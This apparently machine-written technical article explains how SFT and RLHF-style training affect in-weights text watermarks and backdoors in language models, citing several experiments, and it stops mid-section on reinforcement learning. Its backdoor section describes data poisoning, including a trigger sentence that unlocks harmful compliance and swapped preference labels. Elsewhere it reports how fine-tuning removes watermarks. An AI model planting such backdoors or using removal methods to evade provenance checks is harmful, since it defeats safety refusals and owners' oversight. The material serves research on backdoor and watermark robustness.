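# How supervised fine-tuning and RLHF affect watermarks and backdoors in language models

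## How models are tuned, watermarked and backdoored

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Someone who controls part of this process can also plant a hidden watermark or backdoor in the model. A watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that readers cannot see but a detector can use to recognise the text as machine-made. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present.

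Training usually continues after a watermark or backdoor is planted. Companies tune their own models in several rounds, and users of openly released models tune them again. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) cite almost 200,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face as a sign of how common edited versions are. How much of a watermark or backdoor remains depends on which probabilities the later training changes and whether those probabilities carry the planted pattern.

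### The training stages

For a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y. Researchers write this probability as π(y|x) and call π a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. At each position, the network outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

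Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works from example responses. It minimises the average of

−log π(y|x)

over pairs of prompt and response. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so every token of every example adds its own term to this loss, and a training step makes the example's token more probable at its position at the expense of all the others. The InstructGPT models, early instruction-following versions of GPT-3, had about 13,000 prompts at this stage, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Continued pretraining uses the same kind of loss on broad text, usually with far more data.

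Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from the SFT model and puts judgements in the place of examples. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that outputs a single number r(x, y), so that its numbers predict the rankings. The usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers y⁺ to y⁻ is

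σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), with σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

A response that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. The reward model's loss is the average of −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) over the labelled pairs.

With the reward model fixed, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses from the policy, scores them, and shifts probability towards the ones that score better than expected. PPO limits the size of each update, and the objective contains a second brake:

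maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

Here π_ref is the reference model, the model before this stage, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses sampled from π. A response that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference model loses β × ln 10, or about 2.3β, in reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The penalty covers every departure from the reference model, so if that model already carries a watermark or a backdoor, it also penalizes moving away from either one. The exact optimum of the objective is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward.

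PPO's reference can be a model other than the SFT model. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) put another preference stage between SFT and PPO and used that stage's output as the reference.

Their middle stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced to avoid both the separate reward model and the sampling. DPO takes pairs of preferred and rejected responses and minimises the average of

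−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] ).

This is the reward model's loss with r(x, y) replaced by β times the log of the ratio between y's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. The gradient raises the probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻, with a weight that depends on how badly the policy orders the pair. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both log ratios are zero and the weight is one half. As the policy learns to separate the pair correctly, the weight shrinks towards zero. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

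Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples responses during training, as PPO does, but drops PPO's critic, the extra network that estimates how much reward to expect. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines the advantage of response i as A_i = (r_i − mean) / std, using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four of eight answers to a mathematics problem are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the right answers get +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all eight are right, every numerator is zero and the rewards provide no training signal. Because each response is compared only with others in its group, developers often draw many more samples per prompt than in PPO, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. The same book includes the KL penalty in GRPO's standard loss.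 *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning with tools, omits the penalty and takes its rewards from a rule-based checker, so its objective doesn't involve a reference model. "Reinforcement learning" can therefore mean training with or without an explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to selected weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers, or 0.8% of the matrix's 16.8 million. Either method can be used with any of the losses above. A description of an experiment that says only "fine-tuning", without specifying the method, omits important information.

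### Two ways to watermark text

The most studied text watermark is the green-list scheme of Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, known as KGW after its first authors. It intervenes between the model's logits and the choice of each token:

1. The sampling code hashes the previous token with a secret key.
2. The hash seeds a pseudorandom number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a green list, containing a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
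3. The code adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
4. Softmax turns the altered logits into probabilities, and the code samples the next token from them.

The key and the previous token determine the lists, so a different previous token gives a new division. Some variants hash several preceding tokens. Others hash none, so their green list never changes. Adding δ to a green token's logit multiplies its odds against any red token by e^δ, which is about 7.4 for δ = 2. If γ = 0.25 and the model gives every token equal probability, this boost raises the green tokens' total probability from 25% to 71%. When one continuation is almost certain, the boost changes little, so predictable text carries a weaker watermark.

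Detection needs the key and the text, and no access to the model. The detector recomputes the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. A writer who knows nothing of the key hits the green list with probability γ each time, so in T tokens the count follows a binomial distribution with mean γT and standard deviation √(Tγ(1 − γ)). The z-score expresses the surplus in standard deviations:

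z = (green tokens − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

If γ = 0.25, an unwatermarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. A text with 90 green tokens has z ≈ 40 / 6.1 ≈ 6.5, and chance would produce such a count less than once in a hundred million texts. If the watermark comes from the model's weights and someone tunes the model further, a new 200-token text might have only 60 green tokens, which gives a z-score of about 1.6. A test with a 5% false-positive rate requires z above 1.645, so it would narrowly miss this text, even though the text has ten more green tokens than expected without a watermark.

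Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a much stricter threshold, z > 4, which wrongly flags about three unmarked texts in 100,000. A 200-token text needs 75 green tokens to exceed it. The calculation assumes that each token is independent of the others. Repetition breaks this assumption because a phrase that happens to end in a green token adds to the count every time it recurs. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

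Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who worked on watermarking at OpenAI, devised a scheme that leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, which he described in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023). A keyed pseudorandom function assigns each candidate token i a number r_i between 0 and 1, computed from that token and the few before it. If the model gives the token probability p_i, the sampler picks the token with the largest r_i^(1/p_i). To anyone without the key, the r_i look like uniform random numbers, and the rule then selects token i with probability exactly p_i. This works because −ln r_i behaves like an exponentially distributed waiting time, and dividing it by p_i gives a waiting time with rate p_i. The token with the largest r_i^(1/p_i) has the shortest wait, and each token's chance of having the shortest wait is proportional to its rate. Someone with the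 key can see that the chosen tokens tend to have unusually high r_i. With two equally likely candidates, the sampler always takes the one with the higher number, which averages 2/3 instead of 1/2. The detector adds up ln(1/(1 − r_i)) over the text, which averages 1 per token in unmarked writing and more in marked writing.

The scheme reduces variety because the key and context fully determine the choice of each token. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* that it can produce repetitive text, especially when the hash covers only a few tokens. In his talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson says that OpenAI never deployed the scheme and describes Google DeepMind's SynthID as extremely similar.

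### Inside or outside the weights

Both schemes, in their original form, are sampling-time watermarks, which code outside the network applies to the network's output probabilities. In an earlier lecture, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson called his a "wrapper over the neural net". Fine-tuning changes the probabilities this code receives, and may make the text more or less predictable, but it cannot remove the code, which still marks the tuned model's output. A company that serves a model through its own interface therefore has little reason to worry that training will remove the watermark.

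Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone who runs the model also controls the sampling code and can draw tokens directly from the model's own distribution. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that a watermark applied by the sampling code has no durability in this setting, because a user can turn it off without changing any weights. An open model needs an in-weights watermark, which the network itself produces under ordinary sampling. In an April 2023 AXRP interview, Aaronson said that he did not know how to make one.

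By December of that year, Gu and colleagues had a distillation method that trains a student model to imitate a teacher whose sampling code applies a watermark. In one version, the student learns to match the teacher's altered probabilities at every position by minimising the KL divergence between the two distributions. In the other, the teacher first writes a large body of watermarked text, and the student then goes through ordinary SFT on it. In both versions, the original detector and key work on the student's text. Other methods skip gradient training and add keyed random noise directly to some of the weights.

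Later training can presumably overwrite a watermark that distillation has written into a model's weights. If the model learned the watermark through SFT on marked text, SFT on unmarked text applies the same loss and pushes the same probabilities back towards where they were. Later experiments that test whether a text watermark survives tuning therefore nearly always use one in the weights. The survival of a watermark added at sampling time would be evidence about the wrapper and its detector, not about what the model has retained.

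### Backdoors, hostile and friendly

A backdoor makes a model behave differently when its input has a particular feature, called the trigger, such as a phrase, a code word or a date. The behaviour that follows is called the payload. On other inputs the model behaves normally. For example, Sanderson and colleagues took training examples that paired a harmful request with a refusal, appended the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games." to the request, and replaced the refusal with a compliant answer. After SFT on a dataset with a few such examples, the model refuses harmful requests unless the sentence appears.

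An attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling the whole training run. It can be enough to slip examples into one dataset from an outside supplier, which is known as data poisoning. The attacker can also swap the preferred and rejected responses in the preference data wherever the trigger occurs. The reward model, or the language model itself under DPO, then learns to favour the payload when the trigger is present.

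A backdoor can also serve the model's owner. A developer can plant a harmless "ownership backdoor", such as a secret prompt that yields a fixed and otherwise improbable reply, and later try the prompt on another product to prove that it derives from the developer's model. Aaronson has proposed a more ambitious use, a hidden instruction that shuts down a dangerous system, with the trigger concealed so well in the weights that the system could not find it by inspecting itself. He cautions that an undetectable backdoor may still be removable, since someone could train it away without learning the trigger. Experiments on removal therefore measure both how well users can eliminate an attacker's backdoor and how easily owners can lose a mark they rely on.

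For later training, the main difference between a backdoor and a watermark is where each acts. A green-list watermark embedded in the weights shifts probabilities at nearly every token of nearly every response, so training on ordinary unmarked text counteracts it directly at nearly every position. A backdoor shifts probabilities only after its trigger, which is usually absent from clean training data (data that contains neither the watermark nor the payload). When the trigger is absent, training can affect the backdoor only indirectly, by changing weights that the triggered behaviour shares with the model's other behaviour.

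### What the measurements mean

Researchers report the strength of a watermark in two main ways. The first is the p-value of a text, which is the probability that unmarked writing would score at least as high. The 200-token text above with 60 green tokens has a p-value of about 0.05. Gu and colleagues give the median p-value over many generated texts, which is near 0.5 when there is no mark. The second is the true positive rate (TPR) at a fixed false positive rate (FPR). The experimenter sets a threshold that flags, for instance, 5% of unmarked texts, and reports the share of marked texts above it. Gloaguen and colleagues report TPR at 5% FPR on 200-token completions, so a watermark that has vanished completely still scores 5%.

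TPR is a poor measure of partial erasure because most of its fall comes after much of the watermark has already been removed. In the running example, assume that tokens are independent and the detection threshold is 61 green tokens out of 200. If the model averages 90 green tokens per text, the detector catches practically all of its output. If tuning cuts the average to 75, more than a third of the surplus over the 50 expected without a watermark is gone, but the detector still catches about 98%. At an average of 60, it catches a little under half. TPR also depends on text length, since the same model writing 30% green tokens averages z ≈ 1.6 at 200 tokens and z ≈ 3.3 at 800. Two TPR figures are therefore comparable only when the false positive rate and text length match.

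The standard measure for backdoors is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears. A program can check for a payload that is a fixed string, but when the payload is harmful compliance, someone has to judge whether the model complied. Sanderson and colleagues did this by manual inspection. They also measured the rate without the trigger, since a model that complies with everything has no meaningful backdoor. An ASR near zero after tuning means that the payload appeared on few or none of the test prompts. It doesn't show whether the training destroyed the link between trigger and payload or made the payload too improbable to appear in the test.

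A TPR of 50% and an ASR of 50% therefore measure different things, and the pair doesn't show that tuning weakened a watermark and a backdoor equally. In the example, a TPR near 50% means that the average text has lost three quarters of its surplus green tokens, while an ASR of 50% means that half of the triggered prompts still produce the payload. The difference is even greater at low values. A TPR of 10% at 5% FPR is barely above chance. With an ASR of 10%, an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, and an owner who gets the right improbable reply to a secret prompt one time in ten has strong evidence of the model's origin.

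## Watermarks stored in the weights, after further supervised training

Developers put a watermark in a model's weights either by distillation or by editing some of the weights directly. The method determines which weights contain the watermark, and this matters a good deal once users fine-tune the model.

### Putting the mark in

The distillation experiments of Gu and colleagues are the starting point for most later work. Write w for what the watermarking code does to a probability distribution, π_T for the teacher and π for the student. In logit distillation, the version that matches probabilities, the loss adds up, over every position t of a text,

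KL( w(π_T(·|x_<t)) ‖ π(·|x_<t) ),

where x_<t is the text before position t. The text only supplies contexts, so ordinary human writing will do. Sampling distillation, the version that runs SFT on the teacher's marked text, offers one sampled token per position in place of a distribution, but it works without access to the teacher's probabilities, and the two models can have different vocabularies.

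Gu and colleagues used Meta's Llama 2 7B as both teacher and student, and trained for 5,000 steps, or about 164 million tokens, with each loss. They tested the green-list scheme KGW with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, hashing one previous token. The median p-value of a 200-token completion was 7 × 10⁻⁹ after logit distillation, which corresponds to roughly 85 green tokens where 50 are expected by chance, and 8 × 10⁻⁷ after sampling distillation. The original sampling code gave a lower median p-value of 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

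Watermarks that depend on more context are harder to learn. Logit distillation matched the sampling code when the green list never changed. When the list depended on the previous two tokens, the learned watermark was only weakly detectable, with a median p-value of 0.1, which fell to 0.012 with five times as much training. A plausible reason is that the model has to learn more green lists. There is one if the list is fixed, one for each token in the vocabulary if it depends on the previous token, and one for each pair of tokens if it depends on the previous two.

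Weight editing adds a watermark without this training. Unremovable, a scheme by Christ and colleagues, adds a bias vector ε to the model's output logits. The vector has one entry per vocabulary token, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Gloaguen and colleagues tested it with σ = 0.6, so a token whose entry is one standard deviation above zero has its odds multiplied by e^0.6, or about 1.8. The detector averages ε over the tokens of a text and checks whether the average is too high to be due to chance. The favoured tokens are the same in every context, as with a fixed green list. Llama and the other prominent open models have no output bias, so Unremovable has to add one, and a user who notices the addition can delete it.

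GaussMark, by Block and colleagues, adds the noise to weights that the model already has. The owner picks a subset of the weights, draws a secret noise vector ε with standard deviation σ, and releases the model with ε added to them. To test a text, the owner computes the gradient g of the text's log-probability with respect to those weights, which is the direction of change that would make the text most quickly more probable. The test statistic is

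z = ε·g / (σ‖g‖).

If the text is independent of ε, then ε·g is normally distributed with standard deviation σ‖g‖, so z is standard normal and gives a valid p-value. Text sampled from the noised model tends to have a gradient aligned with the noise, which makes z positive. The detector needs a forward pass and a partial backward pass through the model, whereas a KGW detector only counts tokens.

The newest of these methods edits the model's last layer. A language model turns its context into a vector h, called the hidden state, and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix U to get one logit per token. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, replace U with U + ΔW, so that the logits become Uh + ΔWh. The second term plays the part of the green-list bonus. They build the offset as a product, ΔW = GSP, which acts on h from right to left:

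1. P maps hidden states into a space where passages with similar meanings lie close together. Its training target is the similarity that a separate sentence-embedding model finds between the same passages.
2. S scores the mapped state against 254 clusters, which an algorithm found beforehand in a large sample of such states.
3. G holds one keyed green list per cluster. Its entry for a token and a list is δ if the token is on the list and zero otherwise.

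The green list therefore depends on the meaning of the context, rather than on the exact preceding token as in KGW. A paraphrase should tend to select the same list. In practice, S produces a blend in which several lists are partly active at once. The product GSP has the same shape as U, so the released file has no extra component to delete.

### Tuning on unmarked text

Gu and colleagues had reported that further fine-tuning on OpenWebText, a broad collection of web pages, removed their distilled watermarks. In February 2025 Gloaguen and colleagues tested how several kinds of watermark held up under further fine-tuning. They watermarked Llama-2-7B, then tuned it on either OpenWebText or OpenMathInstruct, a set of mathematics problems with solutions, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA. Each tuned model then wrote 100 completions of 200 tokens, continuing news-like web text.

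They distilled the three marks described above and KTH, a scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues. Their work predates OpenStamp. KTH resembles Aaronson's scheme, but it takes its pseudorandom numbers from a fixed key sequence, according to position in the text, instead of hashing the preceding tokens. The table gives the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate, so 0.05 means no detectable mark.

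| Tuning after watermarking | Distilled KGW | Distilled KTH | Unremovable | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Web text, LoRA, 500 steps | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Web text, full, 500 steps | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Web text, full, 2,500 steps | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Mathematics, LoRA, 500 steps | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Mathematics, LoRA, 2,500 steps | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
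| Mathematics, full, 500 steps | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics, full, 2,500 steps | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

Full fine-tuning on web text makes every watermark unusable in practice within 500 steps. At 32 sequences of 512 tokens per step, that is only about 8 million tokens, and the learning rate was still rising to its maximum throughout. If the distillation followed Gu and colleagues in using 5,000 steps, as it did in its other settings, removing the watermarks took about a twentieth as much text as embedding them.

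The distilled KGW model's text also did not lose fluency over the same 500 steps. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, fell from 6.6 to 5.7, and lower is usually better.

The size of the change to the weights doesn't explain the loss. Gloaguen and colleagues also rounded every weight to four bits and, separately, set half of the weights to zero, and the distilled KGW mark stayed at 0.98 or above. Those procedures are designed to preserve the model's outputs, which include the mark, whereas SFT on unmarked text is meant to change them. At a given position, the gradient of the SFT loss with respect to a token's logit, averaged over many texts, is the model's probability for that token minus the token's real frequency in that context. Training therefore pushes down the logits of green tokens that the model makes too probable, and this pressure weakens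 only as their excess probability shrinks.

Even so, the removal was less complete than the detection rates suggest. The watermark can no longer be detected reliably in a paragraph, but it may still be detectable in a long article. If tokens are independent and every text has the same average surplus of green tokens, a detection rate of 0.35 implies an average z-score of about 1.3, or 58 green tokens in 200. That surplus is less than a quarter of the one in Gu and colleagues' model. On the same assumptions, 2,000-token texts from this model would average z ≈ 4, and the 5% test would catch nearly all of them. After 2,500 steps, the test would still catch more than four in five texts of that length.

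With 100 completions per condition, a rate near 0.35 has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so small differences between methods in the table aren't reliable. For example, the difference between GaussMark's 0.29 and distilled KGW's 0.22 after the longest web-text run could easily be due to chance.

LoRA weakened the watermarks less than full fine-tuning did in every comparison. After 2,500 LoRA steps on web text, distilled KGW stood at 0.52 and Unremovable at 0.62, about the level that full fine-tuning on mathematics produced. LoRA had less effect partly because Gloaguen and colleagues attached the adapters, at rank 16, only to the attention layers, which pass information between positions in the text. GaussMark's noise was in a different kind of layer and Unremovable's was in the output bias, so LoRA could not overwrite either one and could only train the attention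 layers to compensate. Unremovable's slow decline under LoRA, from 0.94 to 0.62, looks like this kind of compensation.

Gloaguen and colleagues also tried to confine the mark to weights that tuning does not alter. They distilled KGW into a model, tuned the model on OpenWebText until the mark was gone, and compared the weights before and after tuning with the original weights. They then distilled again, changing only the weights that had ended up closer to their original values after the removal than before it. On web text this did not help (0.34 and 0.22 under full fine-tuning). On mathematics it scored 0.87 and 0.69, against 0.75 and 0.55 for ordinary distillation. But this version started with worse perplexity, 9.1 against 6.6, and they judged it ineffective overall.

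### Where the mark fades first

Tuning on mathematics damaged the watermarks much less than tuning on web text, but the test prompts were general web text in both cases. When Gloaguen and colleagues tested the mathematics-tuned models on answers to school mathematics problems, none of the watermarks survived. They use the term "domain specificity" for the tendency of a watermark to fade soonest on the kind of text used in the later tuning. This is awkward for owners, because someone who tunes a model on mathematics will mostly use it for mathematics.

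A low detection score on mathematics after mathematics tuning could also come from the text itself. Mathematical writing leaves fewer free choices than news prose, and predictable text carries a weaker watermark even without tuning. This effect can be large in code. Bakshi and colleagues applied KGW during sampling, where tuning could not have weakened it, and detected only 49% and 41% of Python programs from their two models at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Showing that tuning weakened a watermark on mathematics therefore requires a comparable score from before the tuning.

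Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, supply one. They distilled KGW into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using a mix of English, German, mathematics and code, so that the model learned the watermark in all four domains. Then they fine-tuned copies on German, mathematics or French and tested each copy on 500 prompts per domain. They list no LoRA settings for this stage, so they presumably updated all the weights. The rates below are at a 1% false positive rate.

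| Copy tuned on | English text | German text | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| German | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Mathematics | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| French | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

The German column is good evidence for domain specificity, since tuning on German left a score of 0.14 on German text, while tuning on mathematics or French left about three times as much. The mathematics column is weaker evidence, because the copy tuned on French lost as much of its mark on mathematics as the copy tuned on mathematics. The predictability of mathematical text cannot alone explain the low scores there, since every copy started at 0.96. But it may have left the mark closer to the threshold, so that any general weakening pushed most answers below it.

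The damage also spreads well beyond the tuned domain. Tuning on German lowered detection on English from 0.99 to 0.35, though the two languages share few token sequences. The network evidently uses the same weights to produce many of its green-list preferences. If it stored a separate entry for each preceding token, tuning on German would have left most of the English preferences unchanged. Distilling the watermark in several domains, including German and mathematics, did not protect it either.

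### Longer distillation

A watermark might last longer in a model trained on far more watermarked text. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this on an architecture based on GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, which made long training runs practical. They distilled KGW into it in three ways. The standard version trained a pretrained model on about 40 million tokens. The long version trained the same pretrained model on about 9 billion. The third version started from random weights and learned language and watermark together, also from about 9 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned all three models and tested each on 1,000 completions, again at a 5% false positive rate.

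| Later tuning | Standard | Long | From random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Web text, 500 steps | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Web text, 2,500 steps | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Mathematics, 500 steps | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Mathematics, 2,500 steps | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

More distillation clearly helped the watermark survive, especially when the tuning was on mathematics. The model that started from random weights kept its watermark on general text almost intact through 2,500 steps of tuning on mathematics. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that this happened because the model had never seen unmarked text before the tuning, so it learned to write unmarked mathematics and kept marking everything else. The long version, which had been pretrained on unmarked text, kept its watermark slightly better than the other model when the tuning was on web text.

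The benefit of longer distillation levels off, though. In a follow-up that varied only the length of distillation, the watermark in a model distilled for 20,000 steps, roughly 1.4 billion tokens, outlasted the one in the standard model. It also outlasted those in models with longer distillation, by up to ten points at a 1% false positive rate, and from 80,000 steps onwards the curves were nearly identical. The follow-up also lists the standard model at 2,500 steps of about 60,000 tokens each, or 150 million tokens rather than 40 million, so the long runs may have used 60 times as much text rather than 225 times.

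The GPT-2 numbers shouldn't be applied to Llama. Even the standard GPT-2 watermark still scored 0.87 after 500 steps of training on web text, while the Llama-2 watermark had fallen to 0.35. One likely reason is that GPT-2's text is much less predictable, with a perplexity above 30 before tuning, which leaves more room for a watermark in every sentence. Even if the gain did transfer, distilling a full-sized model on 9 billion tokens would be expensive. At the stricter 1% false positive rate, the version distilled for longer still fell to 0.63 after 2,500 steps on web text.

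### OpenStamp under tuning

Bakshi and colleagues compared OpenStamp with distilled KGW, GaussMark and Unremovable after two kinds of tuning. The first simulated an attempt to remove the watermark, using 2,500 LoRA steps on OpenWebText, or about 60 million tokens. The adapters covered all the linear layers inside the network and the unembedding layer, which contains OpenStamp's offset. All four watermarks weakened steadily on both Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, but OpenStamp remained the most detectable.

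The other test covered the ordinary case of a user turning a base model into an assistant. The marked models were tuned for one pass over Alpaca, a set of instructions with example answers, and then tested on news-like completions and on answers to instructions. These are the Llama-2-7B results at a 1% false positive rate, averaged over three random seeds.

| Mark | News-like text before tuning | News-like text after tuning | Answers to instructions after tuning |
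|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled KGW | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| GaussMark | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Unremovable | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| OpenStamp | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Watermark survival again depends on the type of text, and for distilled KGW the difference is extreme. The watermark looks intact on general text but is nearly gone on the kind of text an assistant produces, where its average of 0.09 is unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.135 across seeds. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. OpenStamp kept 0.998 on news-like text and 0.45 on answers, and Unremovable kept 0.94 and 0.59.

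The Alpaca adapters did not cover the unembedding layer, so this tuning could not change the two marks that sit at the model's output. Those two kept about 0.7 on answers. Distilled KGW, which is spread through the weights, and GaussMark, whose noise was in a layer that the adapters did cover, both fared much worse. So the ranking may depend less on the design of the marks than on which layers a user trains. Bakshi and colleagues chose this setting as realistic, and many users do tune this way. But they used LoRA in both tests, so OpenStamp has no result under full fine-tuning, which damaged the older marks most.

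Its detector may account for some of its lead as well. For each token of a text, the owner takes the logarithm of the ratio between the marked model's probability and the original model's, and then averages over the text:

LLR(x) = (1/T) Σ_t log [ p_marked(x_t|x_<t) / p_original(x_t|x_<t) ].

This score uses more information than a count of green tokens. Bakshi and colleagues also applied it to text from the other marked models before any tuning. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the detection rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 0.74 to 0.92 for GaussMark and from 0.97 to 1.00 for distilled KGW. The owner of an older mark might therefore recover part of the gap after tuning by changing only the detector.

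Unlike a count of green tokens, the log-likelihood ratio of unmarked text varies with the text's source. No single distribution fits all unmarked text, so this ratio cannot be converted into a p-value that holds in general. Bakshi and colleagues set their thresholds using human-written samples. An owner who needs to state the chance of a false accusation would have to recalibrate for each kind of text in dispute.

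The harder constraint is that the developer must keep the original unembedding layer private permanently. Anyone who has both the original and released matrices can subtract one from the other to recover ΔW and remove the mark without any tuning. Bakshi and colleagues say that the method therefore cannot protect a model whose original weights are already public. This includes Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which their main tests use only as stand-ins for unreleased models. An attacker without the original could train a new layer from scratch, but this takes a lot of training. After 800 million tokens with the rest of the network frozen, perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 for the marked model.

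### Merged and transplanted marks

Users also merge models by averaging the weights of two or more of them. Merging needs no training, and it dilutes an in-weights mark whenever one of the models lacks it. Scharff and colleagues aimed to make a distilled mark that withstands merging. At each training step, they form a temporary model, αθ + (1 − α)θ₀, from the current weights θ and the unmarked original θ₀, with α drawn at random between 0.1 and 1. They compute the logit distillation loss on this diluted model and use it to update θ. The released model thus learns a mark that still works when diluted.

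The method provides almost no benefit against fine-tuning alone. After German tuning it scored 0.34 on English, 0.17 on German and 0.29 on mathematics, compared with 0.35, 0.14 and 0.25 for ordinary distillation. Most of the differences are within the sampling error for 500 prompts. The exception is German text after French tuning, where the method scored 0.54 and ordinary distillation scored 0.42.

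Merging two of the tuned copies recovered some of the watermark signal. An even mixture of the German and mathematics copies, averaged along an arc rather than a straight line, scored 0.70 on German text and 0.53 on mathematics. Neither copy alone had scored above 0.40 on German or 0.29 on mathematics. Merging involves no watermarked text or further training, so the extra signal must already have been present in the tuned weights. The averaging probably halved the changes specific to each round of tuning, while the watermark's changes, which both copies inherited, stayed at nearly full size. A low detection rate after tuning therefore doesn't prove that the weights have lost the watermark. With ordinary distillation, the same merge recovered nothing, scoring 0.22 on German and 0.08 on mathematics, below the better of the two copies in each case.

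A developer can also try to avoid the problem by tuning first and watermarking last, but this is difficult with distillation. In *WAPITI*, Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2024) distilled a watermark into a Llama-2-7B model already tuned for mathematics. The model's accuracy on school problems dropped nearly to zero, and it barely learned the watermark. They found the same when they watermarked first and tuned second. However, Scharff and colleagues later tuned a watermarked Llama 3.1 model on mathematics without destroying its skill, which suggests that the outcome depends on the model or the training method.

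The alternative in WAPITI is to distil the mark into the untuned base model once, take the difference in weights, and add it to any model tuned from the same base:

θ_tuned + λ(θ_marked base − θ_base).

With λ = 1 and KGW, the mathematics model's median p-value was about 10⁻¹², averaged over several watermark settings, and its accuracy hardly changed. Chen and colleagues think the watermark and the tuned skills barely disturb each other because the weight change that carries the watermark is almost perpendicular to those that carry the skills, with cosine similarities of 0.6% or less.

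They also claim that an attacker who removes the watermark spoils the model, because further tuning the marked mathematics model on OpenWebText sharply reduced both the watermark and the mathematical accuracy within 400 steps. This argument is weak because web text would be expected to erode a specialised skill even in a model with no watermark, and the experiment had no such model for comparison. If the two sets of changes really are nearly perpendicular, removing the watermark need not harm the skill, and an attacker might remove the watermark but keep the skill by mixing some mathematics into the web text. As with OpenStamp, the added difference must also stay secret, because anyone who has it can subtract it.

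Making watermarks more durable under fine-tuning itself may require other methods. Scharff and colleagues say that PRO, a method Xue and colleagues published in 2025, is more durable under fine-tuning, but they did not include it in their own comparison.

These experiments used only supervised tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues left out reinforcement learning because users of open models applied it far less often than SFT, and the later studies did the same. The results therefore apply to users who train on example text, and don't show how well a distilled watermark survives DPO or RLHF.

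## Watermarks and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can weaken a watermark even when it sits outside the model's weights. The sampling code still adds its bonus to the green tokens after tuning, but the bonus changes the text only where several next tokens are plausible, and RL tends to concentrate probability on fewer tokens. If the watermark is in the weights, the RL updates can also erase it directly. Developers can also use RL to create a watermark, by rewarding the model for text that a detector recognises.

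### When the next word is nearly certain

In the earlier KGW example, with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, the green share was 71% when every token was equally likely. Now suppose that one token has probability 0.99 and the rest of the vocabulary shares the remaining 0.01 evenly. In a quarter of contexts the likely token is green, and the model then writes a green token 99.9% of the time. In the other three quarters it is red. The green tokens then start with only 0.25% of the probability, and the bonus lifts them to just 1.8%. The average green share is

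0.25 × 0.999 + 0.75 × 0.018 ≈ 0.263.

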